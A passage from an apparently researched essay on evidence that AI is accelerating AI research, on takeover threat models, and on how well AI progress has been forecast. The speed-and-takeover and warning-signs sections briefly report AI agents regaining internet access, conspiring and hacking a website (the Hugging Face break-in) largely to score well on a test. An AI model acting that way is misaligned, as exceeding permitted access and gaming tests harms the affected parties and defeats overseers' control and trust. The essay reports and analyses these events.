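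A better researcher, however, chooses better experiments and needs fewer of them, and can often try an idea on a small model first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that abilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times), that AI probably accounted for most of the increase, and that no bottleneck it could see would prevent a further increase.

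In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), one of the Forethought authors, thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strictest views of how much experiments limit progress, under which extra thinking should hardly have helped. Chips could still become the constraint a little later, which he had always found the most plausible version. Some new methods may also work only in larger models, in which case progress would have to wait for more chips. The result made him much more confident that AI will soon take over AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

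This reading seems right, but outsiders can't check the main evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers who saw it were quite uncertain about what it meant.

### Time horizons

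The most widely cited measure of AI progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other researchers at METR (2025) timed skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

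Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold when doubling takes seven months.

How much this shows depends on whether METR's measurements are reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times, including those for tasks that no one in the study finished. One kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The remaining concern about the doubling time is that METR may have timed more skilled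 people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This does not explain away the recent speed-up, because models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and have improved faster since then, over the range where difficulty rises more steeply. If anything, the growth before then was less impressive than it looked.

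Performance on tests may be a poor guide to ordinary work, however. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons that benchmarks imply with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, using the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time rather than half the time. Benchmark trends implied 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about twelve minutes. Real tasks are messier than test questions, and some that researchers give to agents may be impossible.

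Naam is persuasive about how long a task agents can complete, but less so about how fast that length is growing. In March, OpenAI's agents finished 23% of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and in October they finished 35% of tasks twice as long. Unless researchers had become better at choosing what to delegate, the length of task that agents could complete at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's old trend, though these figures aren't enough to confirm the new one.

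The gains are also uneven. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model on problems whose answers a program can check, but a closed loop of self-improvement would also need judgement about which research is worth doing.

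### Pretraining loss

Another measure, pretraining loss, appeared the same month. It measures how badly a language model predicts text before it is trained to follow instructions. A lower loss means that the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Under the usual rules for how loss responds to larger models and more data, the decline should have slowed.

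That kink could have a more ordinary explanation than AI-driven research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had by most accounts failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Applying two years of ordinary human progress and a backlog of unused chips all at once would produce a sharp drop without a feedback loop. A single company's data cannot separate the two explanations, but continued decline at the new rate through 2027 would count against the backlog explanation, because a backlog can only be used up once.

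The trends in other measures of ability did not shift at the same time. According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they turn longer output into better answers. If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without improving as much on tasks that require long reasoning.

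### Exponential growth or something faster

In October 2026, Google DeepMind seemed at first to contradict the rest when it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment in its organisation. In late November, however, its chief credited recursive self-improvement, and The News International connects this with a faster schedule of releases. Both statements may be true, because if each advance is harder than the last, AI could do a growing share of the work while the pace of progress holds steady. The October report deserves more weight because it rested on a measurement, while the later remark came in an interview.

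METR's data show faster progress than before, but not growth toward infinity, which would require the doubling time to keep shrinking. The fall from seven months to 3.6 could be the start of a continuing decline, or a single step from one exponential curve to a steeper one.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, including a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity, to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures but not on the fourth, which gives models few attempts and no tools. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and another, two to three times steeper, for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For time horizons, Epoch used a scale on which a straight line means exponential growth.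 Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), makes a good case that AI progress speeds up in steps. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Progress at each company was roughly steady before and after its speedup. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to help much, so nobody credited them with OpenAI's speedup. Anthropic's may therefore also be due to the training method behind reasoning models, which it adopted on a large scale later than OpenAI. *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicts that the fast pace will fade in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of spending on chips and can no longer grow so quickly.

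On present evidence, AI progress is exponential, at a higher rate than a few years ago. But the early part of a hyperbolic curve would look much the same, and the population figures show how long a curve can keep fitting after its cause has gone. The data therefore cannot rule out either an explosion or a slowdown that has already begun. A doubling time below two months by late 2027, on tasks that AI was not specially trained for, would be hard to explain as just another increase in the exponential rate.

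Even steady exponential growth can bring abrupt change. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in less than two years. At the old rate, this would take more than three and a half years.

### Speed and takeover

In July 2026, eleven days passed between OpenAI's agents regaining internet access and the start of an investigation. Something that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 7% in that time. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute could conceivably double every day or so in the future, though only as a theoretical maximum. It would then grow by a factor of about two thousand in eleven days, and investigators would be dealing with a very different system from the one that prompted the investigation. Abrupt progress also leaves less time to test a safeguard on a weaker model before developers need it for a stronger one, and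 it makes an error in a model's aims harder to correct.

This is why some people at the companies want to set the pace deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing his company's own loss curve. Kaplan wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within a loss limit while its models became much more capable.

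Rapid change would not by itself imply an AI takeover. The takeover argument requires an AI that has aims in conflict with human ones and a reason to resist control, and a shorter doubling time creates neither condition. Davidson and colleagues worry that a sudden software explosion might put one company so far ahead that its leaders could use AI to stage a coup. That change would be very abrupt, but humans would be giving the orders throughout. The gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe could instead take years, at the pace of Hanson's economy-wide growth or Christiano's slow start, with time to object but no single week of obvious change.

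## How well AI and its effects have been forecast

How much time people have to respond to a change brought by AI depends on how early they foresee it and how fast it arrives. Vinge's prediction limit begins only when minds greater than human ones drive events, so forecasts made before then cannot prove or refute it. They can, however, test Hanson's milder view that foresight fades gradually. If he is right, forecasts should already be getting worse in the fields where AI does most of the work. The accuracy of past forecasts differs considerably between AI's general abilities, the dates of particular achievements, and AI's effects on society.

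### Vinge's forecasts of 1993

Several statements in Vinge's essay are definite enough to score.

| Forecast in 1993 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive within thirty years | Missed, since 2023 came and went without it |
| It would be surprising before 2005 or after 2030 | Right about 2005, with four years left to run |
| Automation will replace higher and higher-level jobs | Right about the work, much less so about the jobs |
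| True technological unemployment will finally come | Not so far |
| The event may surprise even the researchers who cause it | Too early to score |
| Linking people with computers is a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone | Looks wrong |

The first two rows come from the same paragraph, where Vinge said he believed superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and then, to avoid ambiguity, gave the range 2005 to 2030. The forecast can therefore be called either a miss or still open, depending on which statement is used. AI now outperforms nearly everyone at some intellectual work, such as proving theorems. But in October, OpenAI's agents failed to finish more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, which is well short of superintelligence.

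Vinge's range has held up well for a forecast made when hardly anyone had used the web. He got it by extrapolating the trend in computer hardware, the method Popper distrusted. Vinge thought hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s and prevent a singularity, but it did not level off.

Each generation of AI models has been visibly more capable than the last, and companies advertise the test scores. If this is the approach to superhuman AI, it looks nothing like the one Vinge imagined, in which a startled researcher protests that "all our previous models were catatonic!" Researchers are still surprised, but by how soon particular advances happen.

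The last row concerns Vinge's hope that people would become superhuman by joining with machines. He thought this would be easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He was right that people vastly underestimated the internet, but so far it has contributed most to superhuman intelligence by supplying the text that AI models learn from.

### Forecasts of AI's abilities

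In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best AI model would score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The actual score was about 50%.

A larger test began in 2022, when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. They included experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what AI actually achieved.

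| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so the superforecasters probably made one large mistake about the pace of progress that affected all four forecasts. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000, and the experts' at about one in 500.

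The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 32 times the amount actually captured, and the experts' was 60 times. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

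Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the trend changes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In its survey of April and May 2026, panelists forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model at the start managed tasks of 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling about every seven months, the same as METR's old trend. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Most of the progress that the median expert expected by the end of the year had thus come in under three weeks.

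Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same tendency to underestimate progress over the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd, who writes about AI timelines, says his own 2025 forecasts were also too slow. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

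The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict this, since only one of its five settled predictions came true. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The site grades the most publicized predictions as hit or missed at their deadlines, so a forecast that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Amodei's seems to have come true late, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

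Forecasts of human-level AI show no such steady error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates in surveys of AI researchers, but the figures it cites moved both ways. An early survey gave a 50% chance by around mid-century, a later one gave a median of 2061, and one from 2023 gave 2047. LEAP's experts, using a demanding definition, gave 2050 in spring 2026. These dates have moved by a decade or so in either direction while measured abilities rose quickly, which suggests that researchers don't have a settled view of how test results relate to human-level intelligence.

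### The date of the Riemann proof

Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, had a question on when someone would resolve the Riemann hypothesis. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the central estimate was 2035 a few days before Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026. About a month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the Metaculus estimate was still in the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz warns that many users never return to update their predictions, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

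In 2020, the Metaculus user isinlor posted the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million in 2000 for solving each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2025, the question's page also displayed estimates for individual problems. Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, bet on related questions, including *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* and one that the listings site Coinrithm carried in June.

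| Date | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 21 Metaculus users | Median of December 2059 |
| February 2026 | 16 Manifold traders | 25% for a proof by 2028, mostly on people and AI working together |
| June 2026 | 85 Manifold traders | 42% for AI resolving it before 2035 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Tao | 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | 2035 |

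The forecasts were bad, but not quite as bad as the gap between 2035 and 2026 suggests. A median is the date by which forecasters think the chance reaches 50%, and they can still give earlier dates a substantial chance. A similar Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is about AI solving any Millennium problem without human help. In June 2026 its median was December 2035, but its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030.

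The rules for resolving a question also affect forecasts. In August and September 2025, 277 experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). A year later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. Many of those who gave low odds had pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so they were partly predicting how quickly the institute would act.

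But many also argued that the current kind of AI lacked the creativity for such problems, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Their more optimistic colleagues cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that January that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one and would do so within a year or a year and a half. The problem was Navier–Stokes, which another company solved first, and his date was off by two months.

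Forecasters did better on a broader question. In Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 people put the chance at 58%. They had a fair idea that one of the six remaining problems would be solved, but much less idea which one or when, like the novice who can tell who will win a chess game but not how.

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet at three-to-one odds that by 2030 no AI would independently produce a number theory paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He conceded in August 2026, before any AI had quite done it. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he attributes his mistake to expecting the models to do mathematics in a more human way. They lacked several skills that human mathematicians need, but some turned out to be easy to acquire, and the models'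 extensive knowledge made others unnecessary.

Some forecasters then overcorrected in response to the proof. Within a week, traders on a real-money market raised the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

### Jobs

Predictions about AI's effect on work have mostly expected change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. The AI Forecast Ledger also counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss.

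Call centres looked easier to automate, since the work is mostly conversation. In April 2024 K. Krithivasan, head of the Indian outsourcing company Tata Consultancy Services, told the *Financial Times* that there might be minimal need for call centres in as little as a year. A year later, companies still ran call centres on a large scale.

AI could also reduce hiring without causing the mass unemployment that Vinge predicted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's median expert expects the share of new hires with no more than a year's experience at the top 15 technology companies to remain small, near its current low. Some panelists cite AI as a reason. A forecaster who watched only the unemployment rate might miss such a change.

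A superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He was talking about driverless cars, which have to deal with one city and one regulator after another, but contracts, habits and customers who want to speak to a person can also slow the use of AI in offices. Naam's finding that AI does much worse on real tasks than on tests suggests another reason its effects may lag.

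LEAP's experts still expect large effects. They gave a 35% chance that AI's influence by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans, which is the comparison Vinge made in 1993. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the record on jobs gives some reason to think that at least the 2040 date is too early.

### The warning signs sceptics asked for

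Aaronson recalls that sceptics of an AI takeover found it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would emerge from a hacker's basement without warning. They forecast that AI break-outs, hacking and mathematical feats would come first, with agents acting "in fanatical pursuit of whatever strange goals they have".

In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the Navier–Stokes result but before the Riemann proof, Aaronson argued that anyone who was sceptical in 2006 and had followed the news honestly should now be alarmed. He thinks that if the previous few weeks' news had been sent back twenty years, it would plainly have looked like the start of a singularity.

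He has a strong case against people who keep changing which feat would impress them. The case for a takeover is weaker, because the sceptics had said only that a takeover would not come without such signs, and the signs could also appear without a takeover. Suppose someone in 2006 gave a takeover a 5% chance and was certain these signs would come first. If the signs had a 25% chance of appearing even if no takeover followed, seeing them should raise the 5% to about 17%. If they had an 80% chance of appearing anyway, it should rise only to about 6%.

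The mathematical sign is probably closer to the second case. Very capable AI would prove famous conjectures whether or not people kept control, since a computer can check each proof. Still, some mathematicians had singled out the Riemann hypothesis beforehand. Two years before it was proved, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said in Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that he did not want to meet an AI that could prove it.

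Häggström, a mathematician, thinks the proof matters because skill in mathematics has much in common with skill in AI research. One reply is that the problem may have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares conceded this, but answered that much better AI algorithms might then be "easier than expected" too. His warning about estimates of difficulty is fair, but a computer can check a proof by itself, while many ideas for better AI need expensive training runs to test.

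The break-outs are more informative about a takeover because they involve AI acting without permission, though they only partly match the sceptics' description. The agents did conspire and hack a website, but most of them were trying to score well on a test, which is not a strange goal.

The sceptics' forecast has held up rather well. The world did get warnings, and the AI that solved Navier–Stokes came from a large, well-funded project, with OpenAI spending at least $15 million on computing for that problem alone. But many sceptics wrongly predicted how they themselves would respond. Aaronson is sure that AI will dominate the rest of his life, but he no longer has any idea what careers to recommend to his students.

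### Poor forecasting or a limit on prediction

Believers in the prediction limit might cite the Riemann forecasts as an early sign of it, but the forecasters may just have been unskilled or badly informed, in which case better ones could have got the date roughly right. The two explanations imply different patterns of error.

If forecasters were merely doing poorly, their errors should mostly lean one way, some people should do consistently better than others, and a simple correction should help. The record on AI's abilities fits this pattern. Nearly everyone expected slower progress than occurred, experts did better than superforecasters, and Todd's rule for adjusting what company leaders say would have worked well. Successive estimates of the date for the Riemann hypothesis also mostly moved earlier. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence can't know in advance which way they will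 revise, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecasters were reacting to news too slowly.

Secrecy explains some of the rest. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. In the last days before the proof was announced, the forecasters behind the Metaculus estimate of 2035 were trying to predict something that a few people at Anthropic already knew.

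But even inside information would not have helped anyone forecast the proof in July, because the result that started the work was not public and perhaps did not exist yet. About three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been the week before. Popper's limit applied here, as it would have to a human proof.

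Evidence for Vinge's limit would be forecasting errors that grow, in both directions, in fields where AI makes most of the discoveries. Expertise and better methods would stop improving forecasts in those fields but not in others. Forecasters would also have to get broad outcomes wrong, such as whether any major problem would be solved at all, and not only dates and details. So far that has not happened. The tournament's largest misses were about carbon capture, where human engineers were in charge, so errors of that size can occur without superhuman intelligence.

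Litt's explanation of his forecasting error is the closest thing to evidence for Vinge's view. Litt reasoned from what a human mathematician needs, and he was wrong because the machine succeeded with a different mix of abilities. Vinge expected our old models of the world to fail in this way, although Litt's error was about a date and was easy to understand afterwards.

AI has itself become good at forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, a gap small enough to be chance. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cautions that nobody yet knows how far this skill extends beyond standard questions. For example, Claude estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window, at a time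 when the proof might already have existed.

Researchers could ask people and AI programs the same forecasting questions about fields in which AI makes most of the discoveries, and see whose accuracy falls. If only people's accuracy fell, the limit would lie in human ability, and people could partly overcome it by asking the programs, provided they could trust the answers. If both fell, a better explanation would be Popper's argument that the future growth of knowledge can't be predicted, which applies to calculating machines as much as to people.
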